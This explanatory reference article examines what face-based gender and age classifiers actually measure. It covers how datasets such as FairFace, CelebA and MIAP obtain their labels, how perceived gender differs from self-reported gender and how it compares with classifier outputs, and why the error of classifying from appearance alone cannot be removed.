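# Perceived and true gender and age: what face-based classifiers measure

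## Kinds of gender and age, and how face classifiers work

Face-based gender and age classifiers are programs that label people in pictures as men or women, or as being a certain age, from their faces. Advertisers use them to describe audiences, researchers use them to count who appears in films, and some websites and apps use them to decide whom to let in. To build a classifier, a developer collects many example pictures, each with an answer attached (a label), and adjusts the program until its answers on those pictures mostly match the labels.

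Suppose such a program receives a head-and-shoulders photograph of a person with short dark hair, smooth cheeks and a plain grey shirt, and returns "female, 0.93" and "age 34". This output doesn't establish whether the person thinks of themselves as a woman, what sex the hospital recorded at birth, what the passport shows today, or when the person was born. Somebody knows each of these facts, or some office has it on file, but they may not agree with one another or with the photograph.

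### The terms, and who settles them

| Term | Meaning | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | The sex recorded for a newborn | Usually a doctor or midwife, by looking at the external genitals |
| Legal sex | The sex or gender currently shown in a person's official records | The office that keeps the record, under its own rules |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman or another gender | The person |
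| Gender expression | How a person presents through hair, clothes, makeup and manner | The person's choices, as their surroundings interpret them |
| Perceived gender | The gender that observers attribute to someone from what they see or hear | The observers, who may disagree |
| Chronological age | The time since a person's birth | The date of birth, normally from a birth record |
| Apparent age | The age observers guess from a picture, usually averaged over many guesses | The observers |
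| Biological age | An estimate of how far a body has aged, judged by health or survival | A doctor or researcher, with a chosen set of measurements |

The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report for the US National Institutes of Health, describes sex as a cluster of traits: external genitals, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and the secondary characteristics that develop at puberty. In Western countries, medical staff typically assign sex at birth by looking only at the genitals. The other traits usually match, but an estimated 1.7 percent of people have an intersex trait, meaning that their sex traits do not all correspond to a single sex. *The Metaphysics of Gender*, by the philosopher Barnes, gives the example of androgen insensitivity, in which a person with XY chromosomes, the usual male pattern, can develop a body that looks female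 from the outside, with undescended testes and no uterus.

Legal sex depends on the register, and registers in the United States follow different rules. On October 6, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Arizona cannot require surgery before it amends the sex marker on a birth certificate (Fischer 2026, *Arizona can't require surgical proof of sex change for birth certificate changes*). A week earlier, Oklahoma's Supreme Court had held that state law never allowed anyone to change the marker, even to correct a clerical error, according to Vaca (2026), in the advocacy newsletter article *Oklahoma Supreme Court Rules Gender Markers Can Never Be Changed*. Passports follow federal rules. Under an executive order of January 2025, which refers to sex "at conception", the State Department began issuing passports marked with the sex assigned at birth to transgender applicants who had asked for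 a different marker. The ACLU, which sued over the policy, still listed *Orr v. Trump* as ongoing on its case page in September 2026. One person can therefore hold a birth certificate and a passport that show different sexes.

No official record or test establishes a person's gender identity, so the way to learn it is to ask. The National Academies advise researchers to let people identify themselves wherever possible and not to use one of these attributes as a proxy for another. *An expert perspective on diversity-oriented standards for assessing sex and gender* (2025) turns similar advice into questions for clinical studies. One question asks for sex assigned at birth (female, male or intersex), and another begins "I identify as" and offers nine answers. The experts would ask about gender expression only where the research question calls for it, and they accept a sliding scale from feminine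 to masculine for the answer.

Gender expression is the part of gender that a camera can record. Most people dress and groom themselves roughly as others expect of their gender, which is a large part of why guesses based on appearance are right as often as they are. But a man may wear eyeliner, or a woman a crew cut, without doubting their gender, and Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) warn in *Fairness Through Feedback* against assuming that everyone conforms.

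Perceived gender depends on the observer as much as on the person observed. It matters in its own right because people act on it. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of recruiters who see candidates' photographs online. If those recruiters discriminate by gender, they do so by the gender they perceive, even if the candidate would report a different one. The term is not always used this way. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* (2023), a survey of adolescents, uses "perceived gender" for how respondents see themselves, which is listed in the table above as gender identity.

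A person's chronological, apparent and biological ages can also differ. A 41-year-old may look 34 in flattering light and have arteries typical of a 50-year-old. Chronological age is calculated from a date of birth, which a face doesn't show. Apparent age depends on the picture, and harsh light and a bad night's sleep could add years to people's guesses. Estimates of biological age vary with the method used, so one based on blood tests may not match one based on lung function.

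### The dispute over "true" gender

People disagree, sometimes in court, about which of these is a person's real gender. *Doing Gender, Determining Gender* (Westbrook and Schilt, 2014) begins with Christie Lee Littleton, a transgender woman whose husband died in 1996. She had undergone genital surgery in the 1970s, amended all her government documents and lived as a woman for 20 years. When she sued a Texas doctor over her husband's death, the court ruled that she was and always would be chromosomally male, and so could not sue as a spouse. Westbrook and Schilt call the judge's approach biology-based, and the approach taken by her husband, her friends and the medical experts who testified for her identity-based. They found both approaches widely used in 191 newspaper articles on transgender rights, sports and birth certificates, often depending on the setting. Identity was usually enough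 in mixed workplaces, while people demanded bodily criteria mostly for segregated spaces, especially women's.

Dong and Wang list other scholarly accounts of gender as a social position, as a performance and as a subjective identity. They use identity by default and argue that different purposes call for different aspects of gender.

An account of face classifiers can leave this dispute open, because appearance can differ from gender on each of these views. If chromosomes determine gender, the court was right that Littleton was a man, though the people around Littleton saw a woman. Androgen insensitivity produces the same mismatch without surgery. If identity determines gender, appearance can also mislead. In another of Barnes's examples, Ama is female, identifies as neither a man nor a woman, and often leaves people confused about which she is. Nobody could tell from her face how she identifies.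 If the register determines gender, a person's gender depends on which state issued the certificate, while the face stays the same.

Classifying gender from a face is easiest to justify on the view that gender consists in how others see and treat a person. On that view, a photograph holds a little of the evidence, because the treatment goes on for years and also depends on voice, name, conduct and legal standing. Two people looking at the same picture may also disagree about the person's gender.

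### How people sort strangers

Human observers have similarly limited information, and sociologists described how they classify people decades before companies sold face classifiers. Kessler and McKenna, in *Gender* (1978), introduced the term "gender attribution" for the process of classifying another person as male or female. In their account, as Simpkins describes it in *The role of facial appearance in gender categorization* (2011), a first attribution draws on how someone talks and on their public appearance. The private body and the person's story about their own past matter only later, when an attribution has to last. Someone looking at a photograph of a stranger has only the public appearance to judge from.

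Kessler and McKenna used the term "cultural genitals" for the anatomy that observers cannot see but assume is there because of a person's clothes. In one of their examples, a child looks at a picture of someone in a suit and tie and explains that it must be a man because he has a penis.

West and Zimmerman (1987), in *Doing Gender*, describe an "if-can" test that people use to categorize each other. If people can see someone as a member of a category, they place them in it unless something indicates otherwise. Outside legal and bureaucratic settings, hardly anyone checks a fixed list of criteria. West and Zimmerman use "sex" for the bodily criteria and "sex category" for the category people assign in everyday life, which is close to perceived gender. They use "gender" for the continuing work of behaving in ways that others will accept as fitting that category.

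They also report a case where the rule failed. A customer in a computer store could not tell whether the salesperson was a man or a woman, even after checking facial hair, chest, shoulders, hands, voice and manner. Every cue fit both answers. The customer left without knowing and still remembered being disturbed by it a couple of years later.

Such failures stand out because people normally sort faces by gender so quickly. *Sex/Gender Attribution* (Federici, Lepri and D'Urzo, 2021) cites research indicating that people process the gender of a face within 150 milliseconds. An experiment by Kessler and McKenna suggests that these judgments do not simply reflect the body's features. They drew body features and clothes on transparent sheets, combined the sheets into 96 figures with a face meant to suit either sex, and showed each figure to ten adults, 960 in all. When a figure had mixed features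 and covered genitals, 69 percent of the participants called it male. A visible penis raised the share to 96 percent. A visible vulva was much less decisive, since 28 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women who saw one still answered "male".

Wenzlaff, Briken and Dekker (2018), in *If there's a penis, it's most likely a man*, repeated part of the experiment with 40 people and found a similar imbalance. Seventy-five percent said a figure with a penis and otherwise feminine features was male, while only 55 percent said a figure with a vulva and otherwise masculine features was female. In both experiments, observers disagreed even with the body in full view. But they were judging line drawings and could give only two answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how people judge gender in everyday encounters.

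### From picture to label

Software for the same task usually works in four steps, which Quaresmini and Zanotti list as object detection, pre-processing, feature extraction and classification.

The program first searches the image for regions that look like faces and crops each one out. A group photograph of five people should produce five crops, but anyone whose face the program misses will not appear in the results.

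Next it aligns the crop by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then rotating and resizing the picture so these points fall in roughly the same place every time. It also evens out brightness and contrast. This step is meant to remove the neck and background, although hairstyle still appears to influence the result even in systems designed to analyse only the face.

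The third step turns the crop into a useful set of numbers. Even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers, too many to compare one by one. Older systems measured distances between landmarks or recorded local patterns of light and dark. A neural network instead passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic to produce a much shorter list, often a few hundred numbers. Nobody chooses what each number stands for, because training adjusts the arithmetic until the list helps to reproduce the labels.

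Finally, the program converts the list into an answer. For gender it typically computes one raw value per category, say a for "female" and b for "male", and rescales them so that they add up to one:

score for "female" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With a = 2.0 and b = −0.6, the "female" score is 0.93, as for the photograph at the beginning, and the "male" score is 0.07. An operator then sets a threshold. At 0.5 every face receives a label, while a threshold of 0.95 would leave this one unlabelled. The two scores always add up to 1, so the classifier can only represent a nonbinary person as some mixture of "female" and "male". It is also not always clear what the two words refer to. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that companies typically do not document whether their tools classify sex or gender identity, and in practice the people who labelled the training pictures determine the meaning.

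Some programs estimate age directly as a single number. Others score each age in a range and average the ages, weighted by their scores. For example, if the scores are 0.2 for age 32, 0.5 for 34 and 0.3 for 36, the estimate is 0.2 × 32 + 0.5 × 34 + 0.3 × 36 = 34.2 years.

General vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and reply in text, can now do the same job without a separate program. A user can upload a photograph and ask how old the person looks, or whether the picture shows a man or a woman. The model usually processes the whole picture rather than an aligned crop of the face, so clothes, surroundings and any visible writing can affect the reply. The reply often has no score, and the model may use "he" or "she" in a description even when the user didn't ask about gender.

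### Face analysis and face recognition

Labelling a face by gender or age is face analysis, while face recognition means matching a face to a known person. Many writers use "face recognition" for both, and Quaresmini and Zanotti class gender classification as a subfield of it. Both kinds of system start in much the same way, by finding the face, aligning it and reducing it to a list of numbers. A recognition system then compares that list with lists stored from earlier pictures, and reports a match if one is close enough. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, with the owner's face, but searching for a suspect may take millions.

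Face recognition, unlike face analysis, needs a stored picture of the person. The two also get age and gender from different sources. When an airport gate matches a traveller to a passport, the date of birth and sex marker on the officer's screen come from the passport record, so they reflect the rules behind that record and any errors in it. A face classifier at the same gate would estimate age and gender from the face of any traveller who walked past, even if nobody had seen their documents.

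## Where the labels in training and test data come from

Developers use labels to test a classifier as well as to train it. They run the trained classifier on a second set of labeled pictures, and its accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels, whatever those labels record. If most strangers think a woman with cropped hair is a man, a classifier that answers "female" for her picture is scored as wrong when strangers supplied the label and as right when she supplied it herself.

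The labels in common face datasets come from people who look at the pictures, from biographical details on websites, from official records, or from the people in the pictures.

### People who look at the pictures

In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo describe a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, chosen so that seven race groups would be about equally common. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge each face's race, gender (female or male) and age group (nine groups, from 0–2 to 70 and over). Three workers judged each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the "ground truth", the field's usual name for the labels that a classifier has to match. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the picture if the new workers didn't agree either.

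Three workers choosing between two gender labels cannot all disagree, so the rule could remove a face because of disagreement about race or age but never about gender. The dataset recorded a two-to-one split on gender the same way as a unanimous vote. If 60 percent of all workers would call a certain face female, the chance that at least two out of three random workers do so is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so the dataset would list this face as male about 35 percent of the time.

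Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the labels, ran it over the same pictures and rechecked by hand every face on which the model and the workers disagreed. This should catch careless mistakes, but it misses any face to which the workers and the model gave the same wrong label. Whoever rechecked the faces also had only the pictures to go by.

UTKFace contains about 20,000 faces, taken from two older collections and from the web. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy" may return mainly stereotypical faces. According to the dataset's website, a program called DEX first estimated each person's age and gender, and a human annotator then checked the estimates. A classifier trained on UTKFace therefore learns partly from an earlier classifier's estimates.

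CelebA is larger, with 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities and 40 yes-or-no labels per picture, including "Male" and "Young". There is no "Female" label, so everyone not labelled "Male" counts as female. The 2015 paper that introduced CelebA attributes the labels to "a professional labeling company" and gives no instructions or definitions. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports, citing the Hong Kong group behind the dataset, that 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China did the work in three months. It estimates that each labelled about 70 images an hour. That looks too high unless the company had every image labelled several times, because 202,599 images split among 50 people over three months of working days is roughly 65 each per day. Researchers have become more careful about what the labels mean, and *Gendered Double Standards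 in CelebA* (2026) treats "Male" as a perceived category and makes no claims about the celebrities' identity or biological sex.

Google's MIAP labels (More Inclusive Annotations for People) were designed to record how people appear to annotators. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) had annotators draw a box around every person in 100,000 photographs and label each person's perceived gender presentation and age. The options for gender presentation were "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown", and the options for age were "young", "middle", "older" and "unknown". The researchers told annotators that no single feature determines gender presentation, since someone may present as masculine while wearing jewellery, and included women with short hair in the example pictures. They left out a non-binary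 option because they consider it impossible to label gender identity from an image.

Annotators marked 179,612 of the 454,331 people in the boxes, or 40 percent, as "unknown" for gender presentation. This share suggests how many labels may be guesses in a dataset that has no "unknown" option. It does not mean that 40 percent of people look ambiguous, because many of those marked "unknown" were presumably small, blurred or facing away. The instructions also biased the age labels upward, because annotators who were unsure between two groups had to choose the older one. A program trained on these labels would learn the same bias.

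The dataset's makers oppose using its labels to build gender or age classifiers, and as a precaution they set gender presentation to "unknown" for everyone marked "young" in the published version. The labels are meant for checking other software for unequal performance. According to the dataset's summary sheet, reproduced in *Data Cards* (2022), some labels will conflict with people's self-identified gender, but they are useful in aggregate. Perceived labels seem reasonable for this purpose, because an engineer checking whether a car's camera misses feminine-looking pedestrians more often than others needs to know how the pedestrians looked.

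### Birth dates and captions from the web

Celebrities' birthdays are online, so their ages in dated photographs can be calculated. In *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016) used this to build IMDB-WIKI, a dataset of 523,051 face pictures. They had a program collect the date of birth, gender and photographs of the 100,000 most popular actors on the film site IMDb, and added profile pictures from Wikipedia in the same way. They took the year of each photograph from its caption. They then calculated the age label by subtracting the date of birth from the date of the photograph, without asking annotators how old anyone looked.

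The subtraction can give the wrong age if the caption has the wrong date. Suppose an actor born in November 1970 appears in a scene shot in June 2003, and a still from that scene is captioned 2005. The actor was 32, but the label will be 34 or 35. Rothe and colleagues mention this problem because many of their pictures are film stills, and films can take years to produce. They also had to assume that a picture on an actor's page shows that actor. To make this more likely, they used only pictures in which their software did not confidently detect a second face, but this would not exclude a picture of a co-star alone. They say they cannot vouch for the ages but believe most of them are correct.

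The same researchers tested how much such noise matters on CACD, a celebrity collection that takes its dates from the year typed into a search engine. Their program was off by 4.8 years on average after training on 145,275 uncleaned pictures, and by 6.5 years after training on only 7,600 cleaned ones. The uncleaned set was 19 times larger, so the comparison shows that quantity can make up for some wrong labels, not that wrong labels are harmless. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in training, but delayed film releases always make the label too old, so a program may learn to guess slightly high.

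Nothing compensates for label errors in a test set. If a label is two years too high, a program that gives the person's exact age is scored as two years off. The makers of CACD cleaned the test pictures by hand and left the training pictures noisy, which was the right choice if they could clean only some of the pictures.

IMDB-WIKI's gender labels come from the same profiles. They are closer to a public biography than to a stranger's impression, and the two may well differ for an actor who has spoken about being a man or a woman. But a profile gives one gender for a whole career, so if an actor transitions and the site updates the entry, a program that collects the data afterwards will also label the old photographs with the new gender.

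### Official records

MORPH consists of about 55,000 police mug shots, many of them of the same people at different ages. Each age label is the time between the birth date in the person's record and the date of the arrest. Because both dates come from official records, the ages are more reliable than those in IMDB-WIKI, although an arrested person may have reasons to give a false birth date.

The other entries in a police record are less reliable than they look. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) quotes MORPH's documentation on 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent across their pictures. MORPH's makers settled these cases by majority, by looking at the photographs until the team agreed, or by writing "Other". A sex entry could be copied from a driving licence in one case and judged by the booking officer in another, and a researcher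 who downloads the file cannot tell which because it shows only an M or an F.

Test data also comes from government photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs age-estimation software from many companies on millions of pictures from visa applications, border crossings and arrests. Birth dates in these files are usually accurate. The sex marker follows the rules of the office that issued the document, so if a classifier labels a transgender woman "female", the same answer for the same face can be scored as right or wrong depending on whether her visa lists F or M.

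Photographs from official sources do not always come with official labels. *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known test of commercial gender classifiers, used parliamentary portraits, but its makers assigned gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and the look of the photograph.

### Asking the people in the pictures

Self-report is the only one of these methods that can record gender identity itself, but it is slow and expensive because researchers have to find people, obtain their consent and usually pay them. Meta's Casual Conversations, released in 2021, contains about 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants, who stated their own age and gender. Annotators labeled their apparent skin tone. Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, 2025) has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who consented to the use of their pictures and reported their own age and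 their pronouns instead of their gender. Pronouns don't always indicate gender, since a non-binary person may use "she".

Such collections include a few thousand people at most, so they suit testing better than training. In *Face the Facts*, Owens, Freiburger and colleagues assembled a test set from seven databases that psychologists had published. It contains 1,492 faces with neutral expressions, and the people pictured had stated their own gender and race. The researchers chose self-report so that any harm they found would concern actual members of a group rather than "researchers' beliefs about others".

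Four gender classifiers processed the faces between December 2022 and May 2023. Kairos's labels matched the self-reported gender of 164 of 180 Black women (91 percent) and 145 of 151 Black men (96 percent). Those of DeepFace, a free program, matched for only about 20 percent of the Black women. These figures measure agreement with what people said about themselves, which an annotator's label could not establish. But self-report is limited by the options on the form. The databases with self-reported gender and race had offered only "man" and "woman", so a non-binary participant would have had to pick one or stay out.

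Some datasets include non-binary people, but Quaresmini and Zanotti note that these datasets are not public. Researchers typically took the pictures from social networks without asking, and releasing them would expose people who never agreed to take part. Quaresmini and Zanotti therefore trained their prototype, which lets users correct its answer to "non-binary", on a dataset with only male and female labels.

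### What dataset makers write down

Anyone who wants to know what a classifier's "female" label refers to has to start with the documentation of its training data. To see how much such documentation explains, Scheuerman and colleagues collected 277 research papers on face analysis from 2014 to 2019, identified the image databases used or mentioned in them, and read the documentation of 92 of those databases.

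Thirty-three of the databases had a gender label for every picture. Only four of these included an explanation of how the labels were assigned, and only two gave a source for the categories. Another 25 databases gave the overall make-up of their subjects by race or gender but did not label individual pictures. The documentation often used "sex" and "gender" interchangeably, and nearly always had two categories. In one exception, 5 percent of the faces remained "unsure". PubFig, a collection of pictures of public figures, had labels for "male" and "attractive woman", but none for women in general.

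The same documents often described lighting, image quality and camera angles thoroughly. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that the datasets' creators thought gender too obvious to need explaining, and they recommend that future datasets describe the instructions, the categories and the annotators. Their sample ends in 2019, so it doesn't cover later datasets, and MIAP and FHIBE are much better documented. But the older datasets are still in use, and developers can't recover the annotation instructions if nobody kept them.

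### Whose perception counts

Perceived gender depends partly on the observer, so annotators may label the same face differently. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA pictures, cropped to the face. They disagreed about "Male" on 23 pictures and about "Young" on 169. They disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 and about high cheekbones on 512, the latter no better than if they had tossed coins.

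Gender is thus one of the easier attributes to agree on. Youth is much harder, partly because nobody had defined "young". A 38-year-old might seem young to one annotator and not to another. CelebA's original annotators were all between 20 and 30, and people of 60 would probably have drawn the line elsewhere. Nobody can check this from the published labels, because they don't show who gave which answer.

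Wu and colleagues also checked the labels that came with CelebA. Two people looked at 500 pictures labelled "Male" and, after discussing the ones they disagreed on, judged 4.2 percent of the labels wrong. They found one error among 563 pictures labelled "not Male". Some of the "Male" labels they judged wrong may have been correct, because the original annotators perhaps saw the whole photograph, including clothes and body, while the checkers saw only a face.

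If 44 percent of CelebA's pictures carry the "Male" label, as in one large subset that Wu and colleagues examined, these rates imply that about 2 percent of all its gender labels are wrong. Kärkkäinen and Joo report that a classifier trained on FairFace matches 98.1 percent of CelebA's gender labels. The 1.9 percent mismatch is about as large as the estimated share of wrong labels, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be the labelling company's. Another classifier that scored 99 percent might just be better at reproducing the company's mistakes.

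The difference between gender and age also appears when a classifier trained elsewhere has to match a new group of annotators. Taka, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model*, tested three programs on FairFace's labels:

| Program | Matches on gender | Matches on age group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, trained on IMDB-WIKI | 78% | 27% |
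| CLIP, a general image-and-text model, with no FairFace training | 95% | 40% |
| CLIP with a classifier trained on FairFace's labels | 96% | 60% |

Training on FairFace's own labels added only one point for gender but 20 points for age. The Mechanical Turk workers' judgments of who looks male or female were apparently close to what CLIP had already learned from captioned pictures on the web. Their age groups did not match what CLIP had learned as closely, although CLIP may also just be bad at connecting faces with phrases like "in the 30-39 age group". DeepFace's low scores are probably due more to its celebrity pictures and older design than to how its labels were made.

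There is less evidence on how annotators' own characteristics affect their labels. In Kessler and McKenna's experiment with drawn figures, women were more likely than men to answer "male" for a figure with a vulva, so the observer's gender can affect the answer, at least for unusual drawings. The wording of the labels can matter too. MIAP replaced an earlier set of Google labels that used the words "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". Schumann and colleagues found that the earlier annotators more often left people out when a picture included women and girls. They suggest this is because English speakers call women of any age "girls" but mostly keep "boy" for children. One annotator might label a 25-year-old woman a "girl" while another would not.

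Meta recruited annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan to widen the range of observers for *FACET* (2023), a dataset for testing image software. They sorted people as "more stereotypically" female or male in presentation, or as non-binary. They gave the non-binary label, an option Google's team had ruled out, to 95 people out of roughly 50,000. The label means only that someone looked non-binary to an annotator, and most non-binary people were presumably put in the other two groups. The mix of annotators was still uneven, because they had to pass a training stage first and people in some regions passed far more often than in others. Such a test favours people who already see things as its designers do, although this one also covered tasks other than gender.

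### When two error rates combine

Suppose a company tests a gender classifier on 1,000 people, each a man or a woman, and it matches the annotators' labels for 970 of them. Suppose too that a separate survey has shown that annotators match what people say about themselves 98 percent of the time, which here means 980 people. How often does the classifier match what people say about themselves?

If a classifier disagrees with the annotators about 30 of 1,000 people, and the annotators disagree with 20 of the 1,000 about their own gender, the classifier's accuracy on people's own gender depends on how many people are in both groups. It could be 97 percent, which is the classifier's rate of agreement with the annotators, or about 95 percent, which is the product of the two agreement rates, but it could also be 99 percent.

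Suppose a person says she is a woman, the annotators labelled her male, and the classifier disagreed with them. With only two categories, the classifier must have answered "female", which is correct, but its official score counts the answer as an error. If the annotators instead labelled a man female and the classifier agreed with them, the official score counts its mistake as a success.

If k people are in both groups, the classifier is wrong about the other 30 − k people in the first group and the other 20 − k in the second. That makes 50 − 2k errors, and k can be anything from 0 to 20:

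| People in both groups (k) | Classifier's errors against self-report | Accuracy against self-report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 97% |
| 20 | 10 | 99% |

There is reason to expect a low k, because the classifier learned from annotators, and if a woman's short hair and strong jaw misled them, the same features will probably mislead the classifier. But k could also be high, because both kinds of disagreement tend to involve ambiguous faces, on which the annotators' label may be little better than chance. If the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, k would average 0.6 and the accuracy would be 95.1 percent, but there is no good reason to assume they are unrelated.

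More annotators would not settle the question. They could make the labels more stable and show the company more precisely what observers think, but 300 annotators would still mislabel a woman whom everybody takes for a man. Asking only the 30 people about whom the classifier and the annotators disagree would not be enough either. That would reveal k for this test, but the number of annotator errors would still come from the separate survey, which may have covered different people or clearer pictures. To count the mistakes that the classifier shares with the annotators, the company would also have to ask the other 970 people, for whom the classifier's answers all look correct.

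## Why the output depends only on appearance

By doing more interviews, the company could learn how often its classifier is wrong, but the classifier would still make those mistakes. It uses only the picture, and people of different genders or ages can look the same in a picture.

### One picture, one answer

A trained classifier is a function f that turns a picture x into an output f(x). Training sets the numbers used in the calculation, and they stay fixed afterwards. The output therefore depends only on x, so two people with identical pictures get the same output, however much they differ in other ways.

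The facts about a person can change while a picture of them stays the same. Suppose a registry office changes someone's sex marker from M to F on a Tuesday. A classifier that processes the same passport photograph on Monday and Wednesday gives the same answer both times, so its output differs from the register on at least one of those days. The same happens with age if the office corrects a birth year from 1986 to 1988.

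Identical twins come close to being two people with the same picture. If one twin is a man and the other is nonbinary, and both have the same haircut and the same photographer, a classifier will usually give them the same label. It could give them different labels, because a tiny change in the input sometimes changes a network's output drastically, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. But the cause would then be a small difference between the photos, such as a shadow or a stray hair, not the difference between the twins' identities.

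Vision-language models can give different replies to the same photograph because the software draws random numbers while generating a reply. Both twins would still have the same chance of each reply. If a user types "this is my brother" next to the photograph, the reply may well change, because x now includes that sentence, which provides information about gender from someone who knows the person.

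### What training approximates

Training adjusts the program's numbers to match the labels. But if similar pictures have different labels, no adjustment can match them all, so the program's output is a compromise between those labels.

Suppose 1,000 training pictures are so alike that the program cannot separate them, and 970 of them have the label "woman". The program must give all 1,000 the same score q for "woman". A common training rule charges a penalty of −ln(q) for each picture with that label and −ln(1 − q) for each of the others, which makes confident mistakes expensive. The total penalty is

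−970 ln(q) − 30 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 171 for q = 0.90, 135 for q = 0.97 and 148 for q = 0.99. The lowest point is at exactly 0.97, the share of these pictures that have the label "woman". Statisticians write this share as P(Y | x), the probability of the label Y given the picture x:

P(Y | x) = P(x and Y) / P(x)

A real program only approximates P(Y | x), because its training set is limited and it must generalize from similar but not identical faces.

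The meaning of the probability depends on who supplied the labels. If annotators did, it is the chance that an annotator who sees the picture would answer "woman", so it measures perceived gender. This chance can be far from both 0 and 1, even for a single image. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reports that participants variously perceived the same computer-generated "neutral" face as male, female or neutral, and that some found the "male" face relatively feminine. The ideal score also depends on how votes are combined. If 60 percent of workers would call a face female, FairFace's majority vote of three raises the ideal score from 0.60 to about 0.65.

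With self-reported labels, P(Y | x) is the frequency of each identity among people who look like the person in the photograph. A score of 0.97 means that about 97 of 100 such people say they are women. All 100 get the same score, including the three who are not women, so the score doesn't measure any individual's identity. A photograph usually changes the odds of each identity a great deal, so Dong and Wang's claim that gender identity cannot be predicted is too strong as a claim about odds. They are right, though, that a photograph doesn't establish any one person's identity.

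Age labels have the same limitation. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, trained an age estimator on 1.45 million enrolment photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. The estimator is meant to flag people who may have given a false age, but its labels are the same declared birth dates it is supposed to check. They acknowledge that such a model learns to match the records. If many people in their late fifties had added three years to qualify for a pension, the model would learn to add some of those years to its estimates for similar faces.

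### The error that no classifier can remove

If all mistakes count equally, the best answer for a picture x is the label with the largest P(Y | x). This answer is wrong with a probability of 1 minus that largest value, and the average over all the pictures in a population is the irreducible error:

irreducible error = average over x of (1 − largest P(Y | x))

The optimal classification error is also known as the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it as the lowest error any machine learning model can achieve. With only two categories, each picture contributes the smaller of its two category probabilities to this error.

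Suppose 1,000 people look the same, and 970 are women, 20 are men and 10 are nonbinary. Answering "woman" for everyone would be wrong for 30 of them, "man" for 980, and "nonbinary" for 990. Answering at random in the same proportions would be wrong for about 59. So "woman" is the best answer, and a larger network cannot improve on it, because the 30 people it gets wrong look the same as the other 970.

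The program in this example already has a "nonbinary" option, but the option doesn't help the ten nonbinary people. "Nonbinary" would be the best answer for an appearance only if the people who have that appearance included more nonbinary people than women and more nonbinary people than men. In a population where few people are nonbinary, there may be no such appearance, and a program with three categories could then classify every picture without ever using the third.

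The error is irreducible only for a given kind of input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two groups that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. Similarly, a sharper photograph or a view of the whole body might split the 1,000 people into smaller groups with different proportions. A form on which people state their gender would leave almost no error about identity, but it would also make the photograph unnecessary.

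Estimating the limit for real pictures is harder. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes a method that needs no classifier. If both probabilities are known for each picture, researchers can average the smaller ones. In practice they have to substitute the share of annotators who gave each answer, and Ushio and colleagues prove that this makes the limit look too low on average when there are few annotators. For a face that 60 percent of people would call female, the smaller probability is 0.40, but with three annotators the smaller share is either zero or one third, and it averages 0.24.

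The estimate can also be too high if the annotators had a harder task than the original labelers. Ushio and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. The limit calculated from annotators' disagreement was higher than the error rate an existing network had achieved, which is impossible for a true limit. The annotators had judged shrunken pictures, while the original labels effectively dated from before the shrinking. For faces, disagreement among annotators can at best indicate the limit for predicting perceived gender, not the gender people report for themselves.

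*Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) trained networks to predict both the average and the spread of people's age guesses, using pictures with an average of 38 guesses each. Increasing the training set from about 200 pictures to about 4,100 reduced the average error of one method from 11.2 to 8.3 years. The estimated spread of the guesses stayed at a standard deviation of about 4.2 years, since people still disagreed about the faces. The networks learned the spread from the guesses, so the 4.2 years measures this disagreement and not the difference between a person's apparent and actual age.

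### How the population changes the answer

Now suppose that in another population, 1,000 people have the same appearance as before, but 700 are women, 200 are men and 100 are nonbinary. This could happen at an event for transgender and nonbinary people. The picture and the classifier are unchanged, and the best answer is still "woman", but it is now wrong for 300 people instead of 30.

The best answer can change as well. The photograph at the beginning of this reference had a "female" score of 0.93. Suppose that half of the people in the training pictures were women, the rest were men, and the score was accurate for that population. This appearance is then 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13, times as common among women as among men. At an engineering conference where only 5 percent of those present are women, the odds that a person with this appearance is a woman are

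(0.93 / 0.07) × (5 / 95) = 0.70

If the women and men at the conference look like those in the training pictures, the probability that the person is a woman is 41 percent, so "man" would be the better guess. The classifier still returns 0.93 because nothing in the cropped face shows where the person is.

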